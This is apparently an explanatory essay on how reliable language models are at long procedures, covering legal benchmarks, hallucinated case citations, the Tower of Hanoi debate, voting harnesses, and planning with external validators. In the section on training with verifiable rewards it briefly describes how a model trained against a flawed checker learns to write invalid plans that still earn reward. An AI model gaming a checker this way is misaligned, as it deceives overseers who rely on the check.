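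An incomplete answer may contain nothing false, so these scores are not hallucination rates. Neither are the scores on a benchmark from Harvey, a company that builds AI agents for law firms. *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes a task built around a fictional $458 million takeover. The model has to find every contract clause that a change of ownership would trigger and write a memo for the deal team. The memo must meet all 57 criteria to receive any credit. The model is given all the files it needs, so the benchmark tests reading and drafting but not searching for cases.

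In the November 2026 results of Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), a version of Harvey's test, Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3 percent of the criteria but fully passed 27.08 percent of the tasks, the highest share of any model. Much of that gap arises because a full pass requires meeting every criterion in a long task. Harvey's public tasks have about 60 criteria each, and 0.963 to the power of 60 is about 0.10, so Argon would pass only about a tenth of such tasks if its misses were spread at random. It passed more than that, so its misses probably cluster in the harder tasks.

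Whether this grading is too harsh depends on what the lawyer wants. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report that finds eight of ten risks is not 80 percent useful, because a missed risk could change the price of the deal. Toulme (2026), also writing for Harvey, found in *Introducing BigLaw Bench* that partly correct research answers often help, since a slightly faulty analysis that cites the main cases gives a lawyer a head start. Such an analysis is good enough for a first look at a question but not for a client memo.

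Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the Harvey test. *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reports that the best model fully passed 14.2 percent of the tasks at launch in July 2026. The current version, *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1*, also gives zero to any piece of work that contains a material hallucination. GPT-6.2 Astra and two other models share the lowest rate of material hallucinations so far, about three per hundred tasks. On Vals AI's version of the test, GPT-6.2 Astra fully passed 16.25 percent of the tasks. The two versions use different harnesses and graders, but the figures suggest that the best models, when they work from supplied files, now fail far more often by omission or poor judgment than by making things up.

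### Errors that reach the courts

None of these newer tests covers the current Westlaw or LexisNexis products, but a court decision concerns one of them. In *United States v. Farris*, decided on 3 April 2026, a federal appeals court found errors in work that an attorney's staff had prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. The authorities cited were real, but LLRX reports that the work contained false quotations and misleading arguments. The court ruled that the attorney had failed in his duty to check it. A single case cannot show how often this happens, but it shows that the failure the Stanford researchers had warned about two years earlier also occurred in a newer product.

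Citations to nonexistent cases also persist. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 court filings that contained them. They also tested eight generations of ChatGPT models, rather than legal products, by having them draft the kinds of documents that had got people into trouble. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or the name and reference did not match. The rate fell from about 25 percent for GPT-3.5 models to 1.23 percent for the best version of GPT-4o in 2024, then rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases per document, including less famous ones, which take longer to check.

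Liu and colleagues then tested whether AI could do the checking. They collected 1,300 short texts, mostly excerpts from real briefs, and planted errors in half of the excerpts. GPT-5, with tools for searching legal databases, caught 82.8 percent of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines that share with the share of its warnings that were right, was 60.5 percent, implying that about half of its warnings were false alarms. It reliably spotted cases that did not exist and caught 84.0 percent of misrepresented rulings, but only 18.2 percent of wrong page references, partly because the page numbers of many decisions are hard to find without a subscription to a commercial database.

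## The Tower of Hanoi solved by hand, by program and by voting

A short program can check every move in the Tower of Hanoi, which makes the puzzle much easier to grade than a legal question, where it takes a lawyer to judge the answer. The player needs no outside facts, and each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves without changing the rules. Researchers have therefore used the puzzle to test how long a model can follow a procedure without making a mistake, and whether code or repeated attempts can eliminate the mistakes.

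### The puzzle

The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to rebuild the stack on the third peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a disk on top of a smaller one.

With three disks, the player moves the top two to the middle peg, moves the largest to the third peg, and moves the other two on top of it. Moving those two is the same puzzle with one disk fewer, so the solution contains a smaller copy of itself, which programmers call recursion. If M(n) is the number of moves for n disks, then M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1. Since M(1) = 1, this gives M(n) = 2^n − 1. No shorter solution exists, because the largest disk cannot move until all the others are on a single peg, and they all have to move again afterwards. Eight disks take 255 moves, ten take 1,023 and twenty take 1,048,575.

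Another method avoids recursion. The player moves the smallest disk one peg along, then makes the only legal move that leaves it where it is, and repeats these two steps. The smallest disk always moves in the same direction, which depends on whether the number of disks is odd or even. The player needs to know only where the disks are and which one moved last.

### Apple's experiment

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, compared thinking models with ordinary ones. The main pairs were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking switched on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. The paper also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model had to write out its full list of moves without tools, and a simulator checked 25 answers for each puzzle size. A solution could be longer than necessary, but a single illegal move made it wrong.

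They also used three other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, red checkers at one end of a line swap places with blue checkers at the other by sliding into the one empty cell or jumping over a checker of the other color. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Blocks World is a stacking puzzle.

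On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the thinking models or better, and used fewer tokens. The thinking models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and every model failed on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the thinking models began to collapse at seven or eight disks. They mostly failed River Crossing from three pairs upward, although three pairs need only 11 crossings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make more than 100 correct moves in the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, but went wrong at about the fourth crossing in River Crossing with three pairs. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen fewer examples of River Crossing in training.

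The models wrote more thinking tokens as the puzzles grew, but began to write fewer near the point where their accuracy collapsed, even though most were well below their token limit. The drop was sharpest for o3-mini.

The researchers then put an algorithm in the prompt, and accuracy did not improve. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Iman Mirzadeh told Marcus that all the model had to do was follow the steps. That is fair for the Tower of Hanoi, where the algorithm was the recursive solution and determined every move. The Checker Jumping algorithm was a general search that tries each possible move and backs out of dead ends. It doesn't identify the right move in advance, so working through it by hand can take far more steps than the solution itself. The Hanoi result is therefore better evidence that these models could fail to carry out a correct method they had been given.

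Shojaee and colleagues deliberately excluded tools. Because programs for these puzzles are well known and probably in the training data, the researchers argued that a working program would not show whether a model could understand a problem and carry out the steps. They compared this to a calculus exam, in which the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student can integrate by hand. This is a sensible way to test the model alone. But they also asked how anyone could expect a model to write complex code if it could not reliably carry out a sequence of steps. Replies to the paper showed that, for this puzzle at least, a model can write a working program even if it cannot reliably carry out the steps itself.

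### Was the answer too long?

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the longest solutions did not fit within the models' limit of 64,000 tokens. At about ten tokens per move, 13 disks need some 82,000. Apple's researchers later removed the cases with more than 12 disks. But the objection does not explain the collapse at eight disks, where the solution needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that the models stopped early rather than running out of space. One model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early could explain an incomplete list of moves but not a wrong move, and Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255.

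Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether the length of the answer explained the failures. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and started each new request from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, with trouble starting at four disks. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without finishing. The study covered one model with ten trials per setting, but it is the best evidence that the length of the answer was not the main problem.

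Lawsen's other objection was correct. With a boat for three people, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs, and Apple had counted the models' failures on those cases as errors. In its revised paper, Apple left out these cases and noted that the models had already failed at three pairs.

When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved River Crossing with up to 100 pairs. They attribute Apple's poor results to the unsolvable cases, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the models Apple tested also failed with three pairs, which is solvable. Gemini 2.5 Pro may simply have been better at this puzzle. The 100-pair version is also easier than it sounds, because the boat held four people. Two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and repeating this takes everyone over in 197 crossings without separating an actor from their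 agent. The model had the most trouble with five pairs and a three-person boat, a much smaller problem with very few valid solutions.

### Writing a program instead

Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, for a short Lua program that would print the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. The models produced correct recursive programs in under 5,000 tokens, with what Lawsen calls "very high accuracy". Lawsen gives no success rate and acknowledges running too few trials for a firm statistical result. The test shows that models which could not list the moves for eight disks could write a program that lists them for 15. Since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise for beginning programmers, this is not evidence that the models could have invented the method.

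Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn’t an Illusion*, separated writing the program from running it. They tested DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen 3 with and without thinking, five times at each puzzle size. In one condition, the model wrote a program and a Python interpreter ran it. In another, the model wrote something like a program and then worked through the steps itself. A third condition gave the model a scratchpad to record the position and continue its answer over up to five calls. The table shows how many of DeepSeek-R1's five attempts at the Tower of Hanoi succeeded.

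| Method | 5 disks | 7 disks | 9 disks | 13 disks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model lists the moves | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Model writes code and works through it | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Model uses a scratchpad | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Model writes code and Python runs it | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With Python, all four models scored five out of five at every puzzle size, including DeepSeek-V3, which does not use long thinking. Writing the solution as code did not help much until the interpreter ran it, so the improvement came from reliable execution, which the models lacked.

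The rest of the study is less convincing. With Python, DeepSeek-R1 solved River Crossing in four of five attempts at every size up to 13 pairs. Song and colleagues say they kept Apple's boat sizes, which would make the puzzle impossible with seven or more pairs, so either the description or the checking must be wrong. They also report that every model failed Checker Jumping with three checkers on each side, even with Python, and conclude that the puzzle is still out of reach. But three red checkers, three blue ones and a gap can be arranged in only 140 ways, and a program could try them all almost instantly. Either the models must have written bad programs, or the test failed to recognize good ones. The Hanoi results are easier to trust because they agree with Lawsen's.

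As in the bakery problem, an interpreter can carry out a bad method perfectly. *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) gives an example from River Crossing with 20 pairs and a boat that holds four. GPT-4o wrote a program based on a plausible but faulty strategy and returned an invalid solution. The thinking model o4-mini also began with a faulty strategy, but used Python to simulate the crossings, found the mistake and switched to a strategy that worked. Without tools, o4-mini had sometimes declared solvable versions of the puzzle impossible.

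Khan and colleagues at the drug company Pfizer call the difference between what a model can do with and without tools an "agentic gap". Their evidence is a few chat transcripts, none of them on the Tower of Hanoi, so it illustrates the idea but can't establish how often tools help. They also argue that the output limit makes failure inevitable at around 13 disks and say this matches Apple's results, although the models Apple tested collapsed at about eight.

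Marcus had anticipated the use of code, writing that models can make up for their weaknesses with Python, "but even this is not reliable". GPT-4o's invalid solution supports him, while the Hanoi programs show that code can be very reliable on a familiar problem. Using code can also be a drawback when the user needs the reasoning as well as the answer. *From Proof to Program* (2025) reports that access to a code interpreter improved final answers by up to 19.3 percentage points, but that models often gave shallower reasoning and relied too much on what the tool could compute.

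### How small errors add up

Lawsen applies the formula p^t to the puzzle, as do Khan and colleagues. It gives the chance of getting t steps right in a row when each step has probability p of being right. At 99 percent accuracy per move, the chance of completing ten disks is 0.99^1023, or about 0.003 percent. At 99.9 percent it rises to 36 percent, and at 99.99 percent to 90 percent. For an even chance of completing twenty disks, a model could make only about one error in 1.5 million moves.

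Khan and colleagues say that Apple should have compared its results with this calculation. Eight disks take just over twice as many moves as seven, so if accuracy per move stays the same, the success rate at eight disks should be roughly the square of the rate at seven. Marcus reads Apple's chart as showing that Claude solved seven disks a little under 80 percent of the time, which would predict a success rate of roughly 64 percent at eight disks. Claude solved almost none of the eight-disk puzzles, a steeper fall than a constant error rate per move would produce.

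Apple's data on the first wrong move are also evidence against a constant error rate per move. Claude sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. If the rate were constant, the number of disks should make little difference to when the first error occurs. Accuracy per move seems to have fallen as disks were added, much as Sinha and colleagues found when models kept a running total.

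Randomness in choosing tokens was not the main cause either. Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, a setting that makes it always choose the most likely token, and it failed completely at eight disks. With normal randomness, it solved 18.2 percent of attempts at eight disks and collapsed at nine.

### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used a model to solve the puzzle with twenty disks without having it write a program. The harness called the model separately for every move. Each prompt contained the current position, the previous move and the rule to alternate between moving the smallest disk and making the only other legal move. The model returned one move and the resulting position, which the harness put in the next prompt. The model therefore never had to work from a long record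 of earlier moves, and its error rate stayed roughly constant as the number of disks increased.

A stable error rate is still fatal over a million moves unless something corrects the errors. For each move, the harness collected replies until one answer had k more votes than any other. Suppose that replies are independent, that each is right with probability p, and that all the wrong ones agree on the same wrong answer. Any sequence of votes that elects the right answer has k more right votes than wrong ones. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives a sequence that elects the wrong answer, and this is less likely by a factor of (p/(1 − p))^k. The same factor applies to every such pair of sequences, so the chance that the vote chooses the right answer is

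1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of getting through all twenty disks.

| Lead required (k) | Each reply 99% accurate | Each reply 99.9% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 2 | practically 0 | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 99% | over 99.99% |

At 99 percent accuracy, increasing k from 3 to 4 raises the chance of success from about 34 to 99 percent but raises the average number of replies per move only from 3.1 to 4.1. One more vote makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely, so a task can be about 99 times longer at the same overall risk. Voting works well only on small steps. If each reply contained many moves, two replies would rarely match exactly, and Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost would grow exponentially with the number of moves per reply.

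The system used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering, with k set to 3. For each move, the system sampled the first reply at temperature zero, so that the model's best guess was among the votes, and the others at 0.1 to let them vary slightly. It completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

With at least three replies per move, the run took more than 3.1 million calls. The shortest reply in the first round of voting was 256 tokens, so the model must have written at least roughly 800 million tokens. Meyerson and colleagues estimate that choosing gpt-4.1-mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered. One of those, o3-mini, made fewer errors per move but would have cost more overall. A recursive program of about ten lines prints the same list on a laptop within seconds. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge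 that code can solve the puzzle and say they wanted to test long execution by models.

The harness also discarded any reply that reached 750 tokens or had the wrong format before counting votes. Roughly 10 percent of replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1 percent of shorter ones. In one long reply, the model treated a disk as free to move although the smallest disk was on top of it. It found three legal moves where the rule allowed only one, and kept repeating the same reasoning until it reached the token limit.

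The format check looked for missing brackets and rejected any position in which the disks numbered 1 to 20 did not each appear exactly once. It did not check whether the move was legal, which nearly caused trouble at step 10,241. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but in some replies the model read one list in the wrong direction. It took disk 14 to be on top of a peg when disk 2 was, and moved disk 13 there. Each disk still appeared exactly once, so these replies counted as votes, and the harness needed 18 votes before the right move won. A few more lines of code would have rejected the illegal move immediately.

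### When most of the votes are wrong

Voting makes results worse if a model is wrong more often than right. If 40 percent of replies are right and the rest agree on one wrong answer, voting until one answer leads by three votes picks the right answer only 23 percent of the time. Requiring a lead of ten lowers that to less than 2 percent. This hardly mattered in the Tower of Hanoi, but *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found that it mattered in Checker Jumping.

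They tested newer models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2, without tools and gave them a strategy for each puzzle. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8 percent on every step, so voting could correct its mistakes. In Checker Jumping, it made almost no errors on most steps but was wrong more than half the time on a few. Voting on single moves failed with more than 11 checkers on each side, although the puzzle with 11 takes only 143 moves.

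The model usually chose the right move on these difficult steps but wrote out the new board incorrectly. A typical error was to leave one R out of a long row of Rs. GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra B. Different models had trouble at different steps, so combining their votes might help. A simpler remedy would be to count the checkers, as Meyerson and colleagues' harness did with the disks, and discard any board with the wrong number. Pushkin and Abbé's voting had no such check. They suggest numbering the checkers or the cells to make copying easier, but did not test this.

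Their remedy is to have the model look ahead. If several replies about a move disagree, the harness prompts the model for the next eight moves, starting both from the current position and from the one before it. It keeps only the sequences that match the moves already made and counts their predictions for the disputed move. This can help because a model may get a step right when it starts from an earlier position, even if it often gets that step wrong when it starts there. At its hardest step with 15 checkers on each side, GPT-5.2 was right 50 percent of the time when it started at that step, 74 percent when it started one move earlier and 100 percent when it started two moves earlier.

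With this method, o4-mini solved 76 percent of the puzzles with 13 checkers on each side, and GPT-5.2 solved 80 percent with 17, which takes 323 moves. The models in Apple's study had collapsed at about four, although they had neither this strategy nor a harness that split up the task. For the 195 moves with 13 checkers, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens, compared with 1.5 million for ordinary voting. With 17 checkers, GPT-5.2's first 17 replies often all contained the same mistake, so the researchers had to collect 70 replies before accepting a unanimous answer.

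GPT-5.2 ran at low reasoning effort, so its results do not show the most it could do alone. Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5 could keep a running total for more than 2,100 steps in one answer, which also suggests that newer thinking models can follow much longer procedures than the models Apple tested. Adding numbers is a different task from tracking disks, but 2,100 steps is about twice as many as the ten-disk puzzle needs.

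### Who supplied the method

When a model writes a Hanoi program, it supplies the method and the interpreter carries it out. In the million-move experiment, Meyerson and colleagues gave the model the method by writing the rule for choosing a move into every prompt. They also limited each call to one move and told the model what information to pass on. Their result shows that a small model can execute a very long procedure under these conditions, but not that it can plan one.

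Finding the rule may not have been difficult in this case, since Meyerson and colleagues chose the one that models most often suggest when nobody gives them one. They also tried a version in which gpt-4.1-mini voted on how to split up multiplication problems, as well as on the answers. It solved every five-digit problem in the test and about 95 percent of the six-digit ones. The experiment shows that people do not always have to supply the decomposition, although a pocket calculator can do the same multiplication in one step. For an unfamiliar problem, finding a good decomposition could be the hardest part, and Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether every important task has one.

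The program fits the skeptics' proposed remedy well, since a neural network writes explicit rules and a conventional interpreter follows them. Voting is harder to classify because counting matching replies requires no knowledge of the puzzle, but the replies depended on an explicit rule in the prompt.

A program is the better choice for the Tower of Hanoi. Voting would be more useful for work in which each step needs a language model, such as reading thousands of insurance claims, because no short program could replace the model. But unlike correct Hanoi moves, which are identical, two correct summaries of a claim will rarely use the same words, so the harness would need some way to decide whether differently worded answers mean the same thing. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using another language model for this, but that model could also make mistakes.

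## Planning with an outside checker

Voting also works poorly for planning, because many answers can be right. A program can instead check each plan separately, and researchers in automated planning have used such programs for decades.

### A plan for three blocks

In Blocks World, a robot hand moves blocks on a table. According to a test prompt printed in *ARBOR* (2026), the hand can pick up a block from the table, unstack a block from another, put down the block it is holding or stack that block on another. It can hold only one block at a time. A block must be clear, with nothing on top of it, before the hand can take it or stack another block on it.

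Suppose block C is on block A, block B is beside them on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. One tempting plan is:

1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put down C.
3. Pick up A.
4. Stack A on B.
5. Pick up B.
6. Stack B on C.

A validator is a program that keeps a list of what is true, checks that each action is allowed and then updates the list. It accepts the first four steps here and stops at the fifth because A is on top of B. The correct plan stacks B on C before moving A. The validator also rejects a plan if every step is legal but the final tower is wrong.

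Before the validator can work, someone has to write down the conditions and effects of each action, usually in a formal language called PDDL. A classical planner, which is a program that searches for a plan, can use the same description. Checking a plan is much easier than finding one, because the validator only has to follow a single plan.

### GPT-4 with and without a validator

Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on 600 problems with three to five blocks. With the rules and one worked example in the prompt, it solved 206 (34 percent). Of 50 people given one problem each from the same set, 39 (78 percent) found a valid plan.

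In the "mystery" version, the researchers changed the names but not the rules. "Pick up" became "attack" and "unstack" became "feast", which makes no difference to a classical planner. GPT-4 solved 26 of the 600 problems with a worked example and one without. It solved 54 when prompted to write out the state before and after each action. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was relying on familiar words rather than reasoning about the rules. People might also do worse with the changed names, but the volunteers saw only the ordinary version.

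The researchers then took 50 ordinary problems that GPT-4 had failed, ran its plans through a validator called VAL, and put the error messages into a new prompt. GPT-4 could try again up to 15 times. It solved 41 of the 50, after an average of 3.7 rounds of feedback. It also solved 35 of 50 failed problems about moving packages by truck and airplane, but only 5 of 50 mystery problems.

The first result, 82 percent, covers only problems that GPT-4 had already failed, so it is not GPT-4's overall score with a validator. If those 50 problems were typical of its failures, the overall score would be about 88 percent. Some of the gain may have come from the extra attempts rather than the error messages.

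GPT-4's faulty plans were also useful as starting points for LPG, a planner that repairs a plan until it works. LPG needed 8.9 search steps on average when it started from GPT-4's plan and 15.8 when it started from nothing. On the mystery problems, GPT-4's plans gave it no advantage.

### The LLM-Modulo loop

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, turned the experiment with VAL into a general design, which they call LLM-Modulo. It works as follows:

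1. The language model reads the problem and proposes a plan.
2. The model or other software rewrites the plan in the format that each checker needs.
3. The checkers, called critics, test the plan. Hard critics test whether it is correct, for example whether every action is legal and the trip stays within budget. Soft critics judge matters of style and may themselves be language models.
4. If a hard critic rejects the plan, a controller combines the objections into a new prompt and the model tries again. The prompt may say only that the plan failed, or it may list one error or all of them.
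5. When every hard critic accepts the plan, the system returns it.

People can help write the formal description and fill in missing details of the problem. They do not correct plans in the loop between the model and the checker, because they might end up doing the planning themselves through their hints.

The guarantee depends on the hard critics being sound, meaning they never accept a plan that breaks their rules. If they are, no such plan leaves the loop, however bad the model's proposals are. But the rules may be wrong. If the description leaves out that block A is too heavy for the hand, the validator will accept a plan the robot cannot carry out. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest having a language model draft the description and experts check it, but the experts could miss such an omission. A rewriting mistake in the second step could also lead the critics to approve a different plan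 from the one the user reads.

The loop also isn't guaranteed to find a plan, because it can return only plans that the model proposes. In the mystery test, it still hadn't found a valid plan for 45 of the 50 problems after 15 rounds. Running out of attempts doesn't show that a problem is impossible.

Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that a classical planner can be far more efficient when a problem suits one. They intend the loop for problems that are hard to express in a planner's language, such as planning a trip with a budget and a varied list of attractions. On one travel benchmark, the best prompting methods with GPT-3.5 Turbo passed 0.7 percent of the time. Kambhampati and colleagues report that the loop did about six times as well as the baselines, which would still be only about 4 percent for that model.

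### Models that check their own plans

Having the model check its own plans would be convenient. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a sudoku, so a model might spot mistakes in a plan even if it could not write a correct one.

Kambhampati and colleagues report that having GPT-4 criticize and revise its own answers failed. They tested it on graph coloring, in which the solver has to color the points of a network so that no two linked points share a color. GPT-4 was no better at judging colorings than at producing them. Revising gave worse results than taking its first answer, because it rejected correct colorings and ended up with wrong ones. An external checker does not make this mistake. Kambhampati and colleagues report similar results from experiments on planning.

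A critic that accepts and rejects answers at random would leave accuracy about the same, as long as each new attempt were as good as the first. Accuracy falls if the critic rejects correct answers more often than wrong ones, or if false criticism leads the model to write a worse answer.

These experiments used GPT-4, and later models may be better critics. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) reports gains from self-criticism on Blocks World and its mystery version.

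### Thinking models take the test

Valmeekam and colleagues built their problems into a benchmark called PlanBench and kept testing new models on it. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024), the best ordinary model solved 62.6 percent of the standard problems, but no ordinary model reached 5 percent on the mystery version. OpenAI's reasoning model, o1-preview, solved 97.8 percent of the standard problems and 52.8 percent of the mystery ones. When the researchers replaced the names with random strings, o1-preview still solved 37.3 percent.

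O1-preview did much worse on longer problems, solving only 23.6 percent of 110 problems that had six to twenty blocks and needed at least 20 steps each. Given 100 problems with impossible goals, it recognized 27 as impossible and wrote a complete but necessarily wrong plan for 54. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 standard problems in about a quarter of a second each, while o1-preview took about 40 seconds and cost about 42 cents per problem.

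In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), putting o1-preview in a loop with a validator raised its score on the longer Blocks World problems from 24 to 98 percent. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, its score rose from 13 to only 44 percent.

Newer models can solve much harder problems without a validator's help. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new problems of eight kinds, including Blocks World problems with up to 477 blocks. Each model had one attempt at each problem and no tools, and the researchers used VAL only to grade the plans. They also replaced all the names with random strings, as in the hardest version of the mystery test. The table shows how many problems each model solved.

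| Model or planner | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Scorpion Maidu, a strong planner that won one of the tracks of the 2023 International Planning Competition. Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often recognized four of the eight kinds of problem, including Blocks World, despite the random names. Memory of similar problems may have helped it with those four. But it never recognized the other four, and it solved only seven fewer problems in total when the names were changed.

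The claim in *Position* that language models "cannot plan themselves" is no longer true of the best models. Valmeekam and colleagues could reply that the claim never covered o1, which they treated as a new kind of system, a "large reasoning model". But DeepSeek-R1, whose weights are public, is a neural network that produces one token at a time, with no planner inside it.

The planners still have some advantages. Scorpion Maidu solved 31 of 45 problems about planetary rovers, compared with Gemini's 16, and did better on Sokoban and elevator scheduling. Each planner had one processor core and at most 30 minutes per problem, while the language models needed large clusters of specialized chips. Gemini also failed 115 problems, and without a validator, a user would not know which of its plans to distrust.

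### Training with verifiable rewards

Corrêa and colleagues think the jump from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 probably came from training aimed at reasoning. An important example is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers during training.

Suppose a model writes 16 plans for one Blocks World problem and the validator accepts four. Each accepted plan gets a reward of 1 and each rejected plan gets 0, so the average is 0.25. A common method subtracts this average from each reward, which gives the accepted plans a score of +0.75 and the others −0.25. The training program then adjusts the network to make the text of the accepted attempts more likely and the text of the rejected ones less likely. If all 16 plans fail or all 16 pass, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so the problems must be neither too easy nor too hard.

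The validator judges only the final plan, but training also affects the reasoning that led to it. If the model finds more valid plans when it writes down which blocks are clear, or backtracks after noticing an illegal move, training makes it do these things more often. It can then keep doing them without the validator, which is the argument that training moves some of the checking into the model.

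The evidence for this in planning is mostly indirect, since Google and OpenAI have not published the full training data for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) applies the idea directly to planning by training models with feedback from a symbolic solver. It tests them on PlanBench, and on trip planning and calendar scheduling to see whether the training helps with other kinds of problem. The habits may also use many tokens. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that QwQ-32B, a thinking model with public weights, typically needed 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve a mystery problem.

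Training a model against a checker does not guarantee that the model's plans will be valid, and errors in the checker can teach it to write invalid ones. If the checker did not require the hand to be empty before picking up a block, plans that lifted two blocks at once would receive the full reward, and the model would learn to write them.

Supporters of hybrid systems can claim some credit for this method. Kambhampati and colleagues had proposed training models on plans that outside critics had approved, and had argued that a model could not improve by approving its own. The training depends on a symbolic validator to supply the rewards, even if nobody runs it afterwards. But the finished model has no explicit planner or rule checker, and it can still solve problems that skeptics said would require one. That counts against the strong claim that a system needs symbolic parts to plan. The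 weaker claim that they are useful is still well supported, because running a validator takes very little computation and reveals mistakes that would otherwise go undetected.

### A robot arm and a tower of blocks

A robot must also carry out its plan, and even a correct plan fails if the arm drops a block. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of controlling a simulated robot arm that had to solve the Tower of Hanoi with blocks instead of disks.

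One was π0, a vision-language-action model, which is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. The researchers fine-tuned it on 300 demonstrations, half of which were complete three-block games. The end-to-end version was given only the instruction "Play Towers of Hanoi", while the guided version was given the correct plan one step at a time.

The other was a hybrid system that learned from 50 demonstrations of moving a single block, with no complete games in its training data. A program worked out the rules for moving blocks from these demonstrations and wrote them in PDDL. A classical planner then found the sequence of moves, a neural network located the blocks in the camera images, and other small networks moved the arm.

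| Task | π0, end-to-end | π0, guided | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move one block | 87% | 59.6% | 99% |
| Three-block tower | 34% | 0% | 95% |
| Four-block tower | 0% | 0% | 78% |

Fine-tuning the end-to-end model, π0, took more than 40 hours and 68.5 megajoules, not counting its original training. Training the hybrid took 34 minutes and 0.85 megajoules, about 1/80 of the energy. On the three-block tower, the hybrid also used about a tenth as much energy per attempt as π0.

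In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus took the results as support for hybrids and for Apple's paper on the Tower of Hanoi. He wrote that models like π0 work fine on small versions of the puzzle and break down on larger ones. But π0 solved only about a third of the three-block games, and bad planning does not seem to have been the main reason, since even the guided version, which had a perfect plan, never finished a game. Duggan and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to inaccurate movements, such as missed grasps.

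A rough calculation supports them. Three blocks take seven moves, and at 87 percent success per move, all seven would succeed about 38 percent of the time, close to the 34 percent that the end-to-end version achieved. Four blocks take fifteen moves, so the same calculation gives about 12 percent, but π0's success rate was near zero. It repeated the movements it had learned for three blocks, and the guided version did so even when its instructions named a different place for the first block. This is a failure to generalize, but part of it is a failure to follow instructions, which a better planner would not fix.

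The hybrid had more built in. People labeled the high-level steps in its demonstrations, and its data included the feasible transitions between block arrangements, presumably excluding any that put a larger block on a smaller one. The researchers also supplied the planner, the division of the task into separate skills, and the starting and goal states in symbolic form, but they did not write the puzzle's rules by hand. Marcus acknowledged that the system was purpose-built and called hybrids a starting point rather than a complete solution.

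Duggan and colleagues also asked GPT-5 to plan the game from pictures of the start and the goal. It produced an optimal plan in 42 of 50 trials and an invalid one in the other eight. They concluded that such models are not reliable planners, but they did not try returning the invalid plans to GPT-5 with a validator's error messages.

Other hybrids rely less on parts trained for one task. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), a general-purpose vision-language model explores a simulated home and describes what it finds, and a symbolic search uses that description to plan household tasks. Models of 4 to 27 billion parameters used this way did much better than larger models that chose their actions directly. The search still needs a formal description of what each action does.

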